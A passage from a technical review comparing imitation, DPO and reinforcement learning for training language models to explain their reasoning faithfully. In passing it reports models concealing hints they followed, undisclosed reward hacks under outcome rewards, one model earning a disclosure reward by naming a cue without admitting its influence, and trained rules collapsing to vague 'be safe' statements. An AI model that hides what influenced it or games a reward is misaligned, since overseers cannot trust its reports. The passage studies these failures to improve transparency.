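| "No" (chosen) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.30 |

"No" is now 14 times as likely as "Never", up from 5 times, so the loss has fallen. Most of the lost probability went to the opposite answer.

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the network's internal representations. The score is H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖², where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of these representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected texts. It compares overlap with length, as in the gradients. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from public preference data. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen texts lost, and in low-scoring groups the chosen texts gained probability. The number of edits separating the two texts, which Pal and colleagues had blamed for the fall, did not predict it. That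 may be because few replies in ordinary chat data are near-copies of each other, so the test provides little evidence about pairs that are.

In the same paper's most worrying example, researchers used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies per request. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between the replies when both or neither refused. For over 70% of requests, both replies were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

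### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found a second mechanism, which doesn't depend on the two texts being similar. It comes from the reversed SFT step, which pushes hardest on tokens the model almost never writes. Suppose the rejected text contains a word with probability 0.001, and three other words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.099. One reversed step of size 1 changes those three to 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. The most likely word gains probability and the other two lose it, although the rejected word had almost none to redistribute. An unlikelihood penalty would leave these probabilities almost unchanged.

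For a single prediction, Ren and Sutherland proved that the rejected output becomes less likely and that the most probable of the other outputs becomes more likely. The remaining outputs only tend to become less likely, and this tendency is stronger when the model is already confident and the rejected output is rare.

Ren and Sutherland tested this with preference pairs, in the same setup as their SFT experiments. During DPO, the chosen replies, the rejected replies, rephrasings of both and unrelated texts all became less likely. The probability had moved to the model's most likely tokens. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), the log-probability of the text made up of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen replies only from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good reply, and Ren and Sutherland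 suspect that this is why heavily trained models sometimes repeat themselves.

Later work reproduced the pattern. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) found that the log-probability of chosen replies fell by 11.9 nats and that of rejected replies by 26.4 in a model with 410 million parameters, while the top-choice text gained 5.9. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs. The average gap between chosen and rejected replies grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats, even though the chosen replies lost 61. Few developers would train that long, but the run shows that the loss itself does not stop the decline.

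### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward the chosen text for its own probability. The combined loss of Pang and colleagues did this with an added likelihood term, and solved far more mathematics problems than plain DPO. Pal and colleagues instead proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen text falls below its starting probability:

m = β [ Δ₊ − Δ₋ − λ max(0, −Δ₊) ]

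Here Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in the two log-probabilities since the start of training. With λ at 5, the earlier changes of −2 and −12 give a margin of 0.1 × (10 − 10) = 0, so the loss no longer improves. Pal and colleagues used this loss to train a 72-billion-parameter model, the first open model to average above 80% on a Hugging Face benchmark leaderboard, but that result doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that the flaw remains. With λ at 5, the loss still improves whenever the rejected log-probability falls more than six times as far as the chosen one, and nothing limits how far the rejected one can fall.

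Ren and Sutherland tried running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be rare. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's replies to those of a normally trained one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude in 60%. Mouiche and Bahi compared this method with several others on their smallest model. The figures are changes in nats:

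| Method | Chosen replies | Unrelated replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| SFT on both texts, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| DPO-Shift (weakens the rejected term everywhere) | −10.6 | −25.1 | +14.8 |
| IPO (aims for a fixed gap) | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO (aims for a fixed reward) | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

SFT on both texts somewhat protected unrelated replies but not the chosen ones. The methods that worked all limit how much training can gain by making the rejected text less probable. Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's method, multiplies the rejected text's term by a factor that depends on the text's average token probability. The factor is 0.92 at a probability of 0.15 and 0.08 at 0.05, so the push against the rejected text weakens as it becomes improbable. The gap between the chosen and rejected texts grows less than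 under plain DPO, which shows that a wide gap is a poor measure of successful training.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, traced the problem to DPO's derivation. The KL penalty is supposed to keep the model near its reference on all outputs, but they proved that the same DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the outputs in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, if some output outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimal model gives every text in the data at most 1/e, or 37%, of its starting probability. Their replacement, SquaredPO, removes this incentive. It also reaches a low loss with a much smaller drop in the rejected text's log-probability. With β at 0.1 and the chosen text's probability unchanged, a loss of 0.31 requires a drop of 10 nats under DPO and 1.75 under SquaredPO.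 In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Changing the data can work as well as changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues discarded 95% of the pairs, keeping only those with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. This prevented the collapse and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did.

### When the two texts are explanations

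Filtering out similar pairs is less attractive for a property of reasoning, because a pair that differs in one respect, like Winston's near misses, shows most clearly what is wrong with the rejected explanation. But such a pair also tends to have a large gradient overlap, so training on it is more likely to lower the probability of the good explanation. A loss that limits this drop is a better fit because it lets developers keep these pairs.

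The refusal experiment closely resembles the case of a model that rarely admits to following a hint. If all five sampled explanations conceal the hint, DPO can only train the model on other differences between two bad explanations. With a graded score such as attribution agreement, one of the five nearly always scores better than the others, but it can still be a poor explanation.

Squeezing is harmful if the model's most likely explanation is fluent but inconsistent, because lowering the probability of already unlikely rejected texts would make that explanation more likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected texts that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. Explanations that the model has just written are seldom that unlikely, so they are safer to use as rejected texts at first, but a fixed rejected text becomes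 unlikely as training continues. Sampling from the model doesn't solve the similarity problem either, since the models in the refusal experiment had written both replies themselves.

A fall in the chosen explanation's probability is not proof of harm. For outputs sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

average log( p / p_ref ) = −KL(p_ref ‖ p)

which is negative for any model that differs from its reference. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument from this fact that DPO inevitably makes chosen texts less likely. That follows only if the chosen texts are typical of the reference model's output. The best of five explanations isn't typical, so it can gain while the other four lose more. And if it does lose probability, the model may simply be giving the same reason in other words.

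Researchers therefore can't tell from the log-probabilities of the training texts whether displacement was benign. They have to sample new explanations from the trained model and score them. Admoni et al. and Zhao and Daumé both did this and found that average consistency rose after DPO, so the probability lost by the rejected explanations must have gone largely to more consistent ones.

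## What does reinforcement learning add?

DPO trains on pairs that researchers collected beforehand, while RL has the model write new explanations throughout training and scores each one. If training shifts probability from one bad explanation to another, the model writes the second more often, and RL then penalizes it too.

### The policy gradient

RL researchers call the model a policy, and training tries to raise the average reward of its outputs. If output y earns reward r(y), that average is J = Σ p(y | x) r(y). Because ∇p equals p ∇log p, the gradient is

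∇J = Σ p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x)

The gradient of the expected reward is an average over the model's outputs, so samples are enough to estimate it. Each sample contributes an SFT step on its own text, multiplied by its reward. If the reward is 1 for good explanations and 0 for bad ones, the bad ones contribute nothing, and the method amounts to SFT on the model's good samples.

Most methods weight each step by the advantage, r − b, where r is the reward and b is a baseline such as the average reward. A sample that scores below the baseline has a negative advantage, so training makes it less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. The baseline's contribution averages to zero for the same reason that training a model to copy all of its own samples teaches it nothing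 on average.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from a group of outputs that the model samples for one prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes 16 explanations, of which 4 earn a reward of 1 and 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The 12 failures are negative examples, and their advantages add up to the same magnitude as those of the 4 successes. This calculation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions vary. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 gives advantages of +1.68 and −0.56.

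The failures contribute less than their weight suggests. Suppose every explanation either admits following a hint, with a probability of 0.25, or conceals it. An SFT step on an admission raises the score for admitting by 0.75, and a step on a concealment lowers it by 0.25. With 4 admissions in 16 samples and no baseline, the total push is 4 × 0.75 = 3. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 gives

4 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 12 × (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 2.25 + 0.75 = 3

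The total push is the same, but a quarter of it now comes from the failures. The baseline helps when the sample is unrepresentative. If 8 of the 16 were admissions, the push would be 6 without a baseline and 4 with one. So with fresh samples, negative examples mainly steady the update without changing its average direction. This argument covers a single step averaged over many samples, but real runs that use only successes or only failures can diverge, as a later section describes.

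### Where the probability goes

Averaged over samples, a policy-gradient step changes the score of output k by

pₖ (rₖ − average reward)

GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards. In an earlier example, the model's two most likely words were both wrong, "calm" with probability 0.5 and "still" with 0.4, while the right word, "wind", had 0.1. Penalizing "calm" alone raised "still" to 0.59. If only "wind" gets a reward, one average GRPO step of size 1 lowers "calm" to 0.47 and "still" to 0.39, and raises "wind" to 0.15. GRPO lowers "still" without anyone listing it as a negative example, because the model samples it often and it gets no reward.

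Reinforcement learning can make a good alternative more likely where imitation makes it less likely. In the example where "breeze" had a probability of 0.8 and was as good as "wind", copying "wind" made "breeze" less likely. If both words are rewarded, the GRPO step raises "breeze" to 0.85 and lowers "calm" from 0.1 to 0.06. But it also lowers "wind" from 0.1 to 0.08, because the good word that was already common gains more. RL can therefore narrow a model's explanations to the acceptable ones it already produces most often.

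The average push against a bad output also weakens as the output becomes rare, because the model seldom samples it. DPO, by contrast, keeps pushing down the probability of a fixed rejected text even when the model no longer writes it. GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far repeated updates on the same batch can push down a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and a bad token had a probability of 0.3 when the model sampled it. Once its probability falls below 0.24, that sample stops pushing it down, though updates for other samples can still lower it.

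GRPO gives every token in an explanation the same advantage. If all 16 explanations share an opening and have the same length, their updates to that opening cancel because the advantages add up to zero. DPO has the same useful property. If the lengths differ, GRPO's updates don't fully cancel, because its original form divides each explanation's contribution by its length.

When every explanation in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This avoids DPO's problem with pairs of bad explanations, where training favors one for some irrelevant difference. But it makes rare behavior hard to teach, a problem Hase and Potts avoided by rewriting. When exactly one explanation in 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87. Some researchers drop the division by the standard deviation because the division inflates the weight of questions on which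 nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. According to the textbook, dropping it also weakens the signal from rare successes, which may be the most valuable.

### Rewarding only the answer

Much of the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models rewards only the final answer, because a program can check it. An explanation therefore counts as a positive example whenever the answer is right, even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached that answer, and a clear account of the model's reasoning counts as a negative example if the answer is wrong.

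Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how such training affects the reasoning itself. They cut a chain of thought short at each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how probable its eventual answer already was. Their score for causal importance is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between these early probabilities and the final one. If the answer has a probability of 0.95 before the reasoning starts and stays there, the score is zero. If the probability is 0.25 for the first three quarters of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.95, the score is about 0.22.

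A second score, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the answer deleted and predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree.

Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzles improved its accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On puzzles that involve rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, for instance, the model got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points.

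Low causal importance doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because a model could reach an answer early and still describe its reasons accurately. But Yu and colleagues also trained copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On the puzzles where both scores had ended low, these copies were about as accurate as the models that reasoned. On the other puzzles, the reasoning model scored 18 points higher on average. An outcome reward did nothing to keep the reasoning meaningful where the model didn't need it.

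Imitation repaired much of the damage. For eight kinds of puzzles with scores near zero, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini write out worked reasoning, and ran SFT on that reasoning without the final answers. They then ran the same outcome-based RL:

| Expert examples before RL | Causal importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
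| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also ended higher, at 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% with none. The rise in causal importance suggests that the learner came to rely on the kind of reasoning it had copied. RL alone did not produce this reliance, probably because the learner almost never wrote such reasoning, so RL had little to reinforce.

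Larger models trained mainly on outcomes can disclose what influenced their answers much more often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that when a cue in the prompt influenced an answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The outcome reward may not have caused this improvement. According to the textbook, DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on over 100,000 filtered samples of reasoning before its main RL stage, and the puzzle experiments suggest that such a step matters. The paper also reports evidence that reward models, which score how good a reply looks, make models less faithful. That would favor checking answers automatically over using a score that can reward plausible explanations.

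It also matters what the outcome reward reinforces. When Turpin and colleagues rewarded a model for following hints, undisclosed reward hacks became the norm unless the model had first learned to mention the hints.

### Rewarding the explanation

An alternative is to add the desired property to the reward. Yu and colleagues added either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a right answer. Each run rewarded only one of the scores, but both rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. The training required no expert examples. The model could have raised its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also computed a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question. That version also rose.

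A similar reward failed in *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained models to decide when to act and when to abstain. The reward measured how much a model's behavior changed when the researchers disturbed its reasoning. After training, the model was no more faithful than the original or a model trained on accuracy alone, and even the quantity the reward targeted had not improved. One explanation in the paper is that the measure depended mostly on whether reasoning text was present, so a model could earn more reward by relying on having some text there without using its content.

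The causal importance score may share this weakness, since cutting reasoning short changes its length and format as well as its content. The stricter sufficiency score is better evidence, because it depends on what another model can recover from the text. *Why2Speak* repeated the accuracy-only training with three random seeds and found more variation among those runs than between the two rewards. A difference found with only one run per reward could therefore be mostly noise.

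### Agreement between separate prompts

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement between a model's outputs from different prompts. One prompt asks the model how it behaves on some class of inputs, and another gives it an input from that class. The model answers each without seeing its answer to the other, and a scoring function checks whether the description predicts the behavior. Training can then change the description, the behavior, or both to make them agree.

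Their first experiment used 100 named imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers used SFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin. For 50 of the coins, they also taught it to write a one-line program giving the probability. For the other 50, they trained it only on flips, so it could imitate these coins but had never described them.

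RL then trained it to describe 40 of those 50 coins. For each coin, the model wrote ten programs and produced a sequence of flips. If the flips contained h heads and t tails, a program that stated a probability q earned

[ h log q + t log(1 − q) ] / (h + t)

If 70 of 100 flips are heads, stating 0.7 scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The highest-scoring answer is always the actual share of heads. GRPO turned the ten scores into advantages, so below-average programs served as negative examples. A separate penalty kept the flips themselves from changing much.

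The researchers measured the result with

R² = 1 − Σ (stated − actual)² / Σ (actual − average)²

An R² of 1 means the descriptions match the model's own flips perfectly, and stating the average probability for every coin gives an R² of 0. On the 40 coins used in RL, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the 10 coins the model had never been trained to describe, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

A comparison model was trained by SFT on the true probabilities of 90 coins, all except the same 10. On those 10, it scored 0.62 against its own flips, about the same as RL, and slightly higher than RL against the true probabilities, 0.69 to 0.63. With only ten coins and one random seed, neither difference is strong evidence that one method works better. On the 40 coins used in RL, the comparison model scored 1.00 against the true probabilities, which it had been trained on, while RL scored 0.60.

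Direct supervision matched RL on new coins and beat it on the coins with labels. The model needed no negative examples to learn to describe itself when it could copy the right description. RL reached similar generalization without true labels for the 40 coins, but even that may not have required RL. The reward depends on the flips only through the number of heads, so researchers could have counted the heads, written the resulting probability into a program, and run SFT on it. Pres and colleagues did not test this, although it resembles most of the successful imitation experiments described earlier.

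### When nobody can write the right explanation

RL is more useful when a good explanation is easier to recognize than to write. In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B described in two or three sentences how it handles a type of request, such as requests that involve discrimination or private data. No list of correct rules exists for this model. Eight copies of the model, each told to favor or reject a particular moral theory, judged whether a response followed the stated rule, and their average verdict was the reward. Using different viewpoints made it harder for a vague rule to earn a high reward, because the copies would interpret it differently.

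To test the trained rules, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each one and wrote new requests close to its boundary. According to the rule, the model being trained would refuse some of these and answer the others. Before training, it refused only 36% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. After RL on the rules alone, it refused 92% of them and still answered 99% of those it was supposed to answer.

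A second test used 400 borderline requests that Gemini wrote without seeing any rule. Gemini predicted, with and without the rule, whether the model would refuse each one. The normalized gain, which Mayne and colleagues also used, rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Since Gemini was right about 73% of the time without a rule, a gain of 0.81 implies that it was right about 95% of the time with one.

The trained rules show how the model achieved this. One request was to screen university applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and flag minority candidates who might struggle. The original model's rule was not to promote discrimination, but it offered to do the screening. After training, it still engaged with the request, but its rule for that category prohibited only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. The new rule is more accurate, and an auditor can see from it that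 the model is permissive, but it covers little of what makes this request difficult. Part of the rise from 36% to 92% may come from the move to extreme cases, which a model refuses more reliably.

Training the behavior to match the rules had the opposite strengths. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalized gain fell to −0.29. The rules stayed vague while the model became more cautious in general, so an observer could predict its behavior about as well without them. Training both the rules and the behavior gave intermediate results, with a gain of 0.66 and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

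Comparing outputs across prompts seems to have been important. In a control run, the judge was given the rule and the request but no response, and had to decide whether the rule described how the model would behave. The best average agreement between rules and responses was 0.42 in that run, compared with 0.84 when the jury was given both. But the experiment had no SFT comparison, so it doesn't show that imitating the rules the jury rated highest would have done worse.

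The reward can also fail to separate good rules from bad ones. Early versions of the training often ended with the model giving "be safe" as the rule for every type of request, a rule that hardly any response contradicts. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the rules became only slightly more informative. That model complied with almost everything, so both vague and precise rules matched its behavior. The experiment lacked requests that the model would refuse, which would have exposed rules that were wrong about when it refuses.

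### Detection and disclosure

In experiments by Cheah and colleagues, SFT on yes/no labels taught two models to detect the influence of an inserted word or phrase, but not to disclose it. RL may seem to have succeeded where SFT failed. For RL, the models wrote 16 explanations of each decision. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The same kind of sentence could therefore be a positive example for one input and a negative example for another.

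The appendix gives these correlations between influence and mention, where "new datasets" are ones that the models did not train on:

| Model and insertion | Before RL | After RL | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, suggested answer | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
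| Qwen3-8B, suggested answer | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

RL clearly changed what the models mentioned. Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer to new datasets as consistent, but the scores for random words on those datasets stayed close to zero. They also report in the main text that Llama's training on random words carried over to suggested answers, with a correlation of 0.178. The appendix lists that figure for transfer in the opposite direction, and only 0.057 for transfer from random words to suggested answers.

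The SFT scores are less certain. For suggested answers, the main text gives the same scores for SFT as for RL, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The appendix has the same RL scores but lists 0.592 for Qwen after SFT. Its SFT scores for Llama seem to be in the wrong rows, since they show each model doing best on the kind of insertion it had not trained on. These discrepancies don't affect the finding that SFT taught detection, but they prevent a precise comparison of SFT with RL.

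The appendix's table of disclosure scores has no row for SFT, and comparing SFT with RL on disclosure would not be fair anyway because the two methods had different targets. SFT trained the models to output a single yes or no, while RL trained them to write explanations that mention the right words. A fair test would use SFT to train the models on the explanations that received a reward in RL.

The reward also counts any mention of the insertion, even if the explanation doesn't say that it influenced the answer. For example, Qwen switched its answer to "neutral" after the prompt said that a colleague had chosen that option. The trained model gave an ordinary argument for "neutral" and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned the full reward because it contains the word "colleague", although it doesn't say that the colleague's opinion changed the answer. The researchers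 checked for two other shortcuts. The trained models did not copy noticeably more of the prompt, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention a harmless word by accident.

The explanations were newly generated, but the labels for which insertions mattered were the fixed ones described earlier, which become outdated as the model changes. The paper is inconsistent about which decisions the evaluation used. According to one passage, it used the trained model's current decisions, but according to the limitations section, it used the original ones. If the limitations section is right, the scores measure how well the trained models explain an earlier version's decisions.

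## What do matched comparisons of imitation and preference training show?

Researchers can measure what negative examples contribute by training two copies of a model on the same good explanations and showing the bad ones to only one copy. Few experiments on explanations do this. Cheah and colleagues, for example, gave SFT and RL different targets. Admoni and colleagues did make this comparison, as did Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. DPO did better than SFT in both studies, but SFT usually helped in one and clearly did harm in the other.

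### Imitation that lowered consistency

Admoni and colleagues used about 10,900 commonsense questions from the ECQA dataset. They had Llama-3.1-8B write five explanations for each answer in the training set. With LIME as the attribution method, they ran SFT on the best explanation for each answer, and DPO on the same explanation paired with the worst.

Each trained model then answered about 1,100 new questions and explained every answer five times. The consistency scores below are correlations multiplied by 100:

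| | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of five explanations | 5.0 | −3.5 | 7.9 |
| Average | 18.2 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Best of five explanations | 31.3 | 24.5 | 33.5 |
| Accuracy of answers | 70.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |

The margin of error on each average is about 0.2 points, so the choice of test questions doesn't explain either change. It doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

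In another test, the original model gave the answers and the trained model only explained them. The averages were 11.4 after SFT and 20.2 after DPO. Most of the fall under SFT therefore comes from how the trained model explains answers rather than how it chooses them.

DPO's gain is real but modest. The best of the original model's five explanations averaged 31.3, and DPO moved the average about 18% of the way to that score. DPO raised the average by 1.1 to 5.2 points in all eight combinations of two Llama models, two question sets and two attribution methods. On two other question sets, which the models had not trained on, average consistency rose by 9.5% to 14.3% relative to the original models.

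Admoni and colleagues tested SFT in only one of those eight combinations, but they conclude that the contrast between chosen and rejected explanations is "essential". A result from one model, one dataset and one attribution method can't support such a general claim.

DPO's benefit may also depend on the model. When Admoni and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the worst explanations went from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.2 to 23.2. The gains of 0.04 points are close to nothing, and the median fell by more than twenty times as much. The researchers still see the same pattern as in the Llama models, with the weakest explanations gaining most.

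### Why did the score fall below its starting point?

A lack of negative examples could explain why SFT failed to improve the model, but not why it made the model worse. The average should have stayed near 18.2 if the best explanations were too similar to the rest for SFT to learn the difference, or risen toward 31.3 if SFT had learned to write explanations like the best ones. Imitation can also make bad explanations more likely along with good ones, but the model had written all of these explanations itself, so making them all more likely together would barely change the average.

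Errors in choosing the best explanation, though probably common, don't explain the fall either. LIME and the gradient-based attribution method picked the same best explanation out of five for only about 20% of questions, the rate expected by chance. But if LIME's choices were pure noise, SFT would have been copying randomly chosen samples, which on average teaches a model nothing about consistency. The DPO model also learned something useful from the same choices.

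Overfitting is a more plausible explanation. Both methods went through the training data ten times. If the listed batch size applies to each of the eight accumulation steps, each batch had 128 examples and each method made about 600 updates. SFT had only one explanation per question to copy, and its loss keeps falling until the model gives that exact text a probability of 1. SFT's learning rate was also 65% higher than DPO's.

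DPO had a strong brake that SFT lacked. Its β was 5.13, about fifty times the common setting of 0.1. The margin therefore reaches 3 after only a small change in the log-probability gap between the two explanations:

change in gap = 3 / 5.13 ≈ 0.58 nats

At a margin of 3, the weight DPO gives a pair's gradient is about a tenth of its starting value. To reach that margin, the chosen explanation has to become only 1.8 times as probable relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the gap would have to grow by 30 nats.

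The DPO model therefore probably stayed much closer to the original than the SFT model did. This matters because the scores came from the original model's attributions, which become outdated as the model changes. DPO differed from SFT both in using negative examples and in limiting how far the model moved from the original, so the experiment can't show which difference protected the DPO model.

Admoni and colleagues selected models using a separate set of validation questions. If they had selected the SFT model by its consistency, a copy saved very early in training should have scored close to 18.2. Either they selected it by something else, such as its loss, or the damage began early.

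The way they sampled explanations may also have contributed. They used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely words, and restricted each choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Suppose the next word is "wind" with a probability of 0.6, "calm" with 0.3 or "rope" with 0.1. Under these settings, the model writes "wind" 73% of the time, "calm" 27% of the time and "rope" never. Copying such samples makes a model more certain of its favorite words, even if someone picks the samples at random. (The result that a model learns nothing on average from its own samples holds only when it samples from its full, unaltered probabilities.)

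In DPO, the chosen and rejected explanations share this bias toward likely words, so much of it cancels. The rejected explanations may have helped partly by reducing this side effect of sampling, not only by showing the model examples of inconsistent explanations.

Greater certainty could lower the rank correlation without making the text of the explanations worse. If the model has become sure of its phrasing regardless of the question, most words in the question will have little influence, and noise will largely determine how they rank by influence.

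The cosine similarity results also fit this account. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the words with the largest attributions, and Admoni and colleagues found that SFT hardly changed it (from 8.1 to 8.2) when the trained model both answered and explained. Suppose four words have attributions of 10, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the answer, and 10, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the explanation. The cosine similarity is above 0.99, but the rank correlation is only 0.2 because the three weak words are in reverse order. SFT may have changed the order of the weak attributions without much effect on the strong ones, though nobody has tested this.

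A loss of variety seems less likely. If the SFT model had begun to write nearly the same explanation five times, its best and worst scores should have moved closer together. Instead, the gap grew slightly, from 26.3 to 27.9 points. This evidence isn't conclusive, because measurement noise would produce some gap even if the five texts were identical.

A few more training runs could separate these causes. SFT on a randomly chosen explanation for each question would show whether selecting the best explanation contributes to the fall. SFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model would give imitation a constraint similar to DPO's. Scoring the SFT model after each pass through the data would show when the fall began.

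### A broader test

Sun and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on chains of thought, using Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. Each model wrote 40 chains per question. The researchers scored the chains, used the best one for SFT, and paired it with the worst for DPO.

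They did this separately for five measures of faithfulness. Four of the measures alter a chain of thought and record how far the probability of the original answer falls:

- Early answering cuts off a third of the chain.
- Adding a mistake replaces one word with its opposite and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler tokens replace the chain with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the chain, which should leave the answer unchanged if the chain is faithful.

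The fifth measure, parametric faithfulness, uses further training to make the model forget the content of one step at a time. The score is the share of steps for which this changes the answer.

Each method had 30 runs, covering five measures, three models and two question sets. SFT improved the measure it trained for in 26 of its runs, and DPO did so in 29. The average score across all measures, including those a run had not trained for, rose by 0.013 under SFT and 0.020 under DPO. Imitating the best examples usually helped, unlike in the experiment by Admoni and colleagues.

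Sun and colleagues, like Admoni and colleagues, conclude that imitation is not enough and that contrast gives better guidance. Their detailed results make the case for contrast look narrower. The average gains on the measure that each run trained for were:

| Measure trained for | SFT | DPO | Runs in which DPO gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.020 | 0.034 | 4 of 6 |
| Adding a mistake | −0.011 | 0.108 | 6 of 6 |
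| Filler tokens | 0.024 | 0.019 | 1 of 6 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.011 | 0.016 | 4 of 6 |
| Parametric faithfulness | 0.044 | 0.037 | 3 of 6 |

Across all five measures, DPO improved the trained measure by an average of 0.043 and SFT by 0.018. Nearly all of that difference comes from the runs that trained models to be more sensitive to an inserted mistake. Without those runs, the average gains are 0.027 for DPO and 0.025 for SFT, and DPO gained more in 12 of the 24 remaining comparisons and SFT in the other 12.

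It's not clear why this measure is different. Shorter chains may be part of the reason, since they give the model fewer chances to recover from a wrong word. Sun and colleagues read some of the chains that had improved most under DPO. In eight cases from Qwen on OpenBookQA that improved greatly on this measure alone, DPO had mostly removed repetition, cutting the average length from 899 to 730 characters. But length can't be the whole explanation, because training for this measure barely changed the average length of Qwen's chains on LogiQA, where the gain was much larger.

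Results were mixed for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that SFT had made less consistent in the study by Admoni and colleagues. On LogiQA, SFT on the chains with the best parametric faithfulness lowered the other four scores in the table. On OpenBookQA, SFT improved three of the five measures more than DPO did. This suggests that the harm from imitation depends on the task and the measure as well as the model.

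SFT may have worked better here partly because the researchers chose from more samples. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 40 samples averages 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. A larger gap between the best sample and the mean gives SFT more to learn from, but it also widens the contrast in DPO's pairs, so it doesn't by itself favor either method.

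SFT also raised accuracy slightly more than DPO on OpenBookQA, by an average of 7.8 percentage points compared with 6.3. On LogiQA, neither method changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points on average. A developer who cares about both accuracy and faithfulness would have no clear reason to prefer DPO on OpenBookQA.

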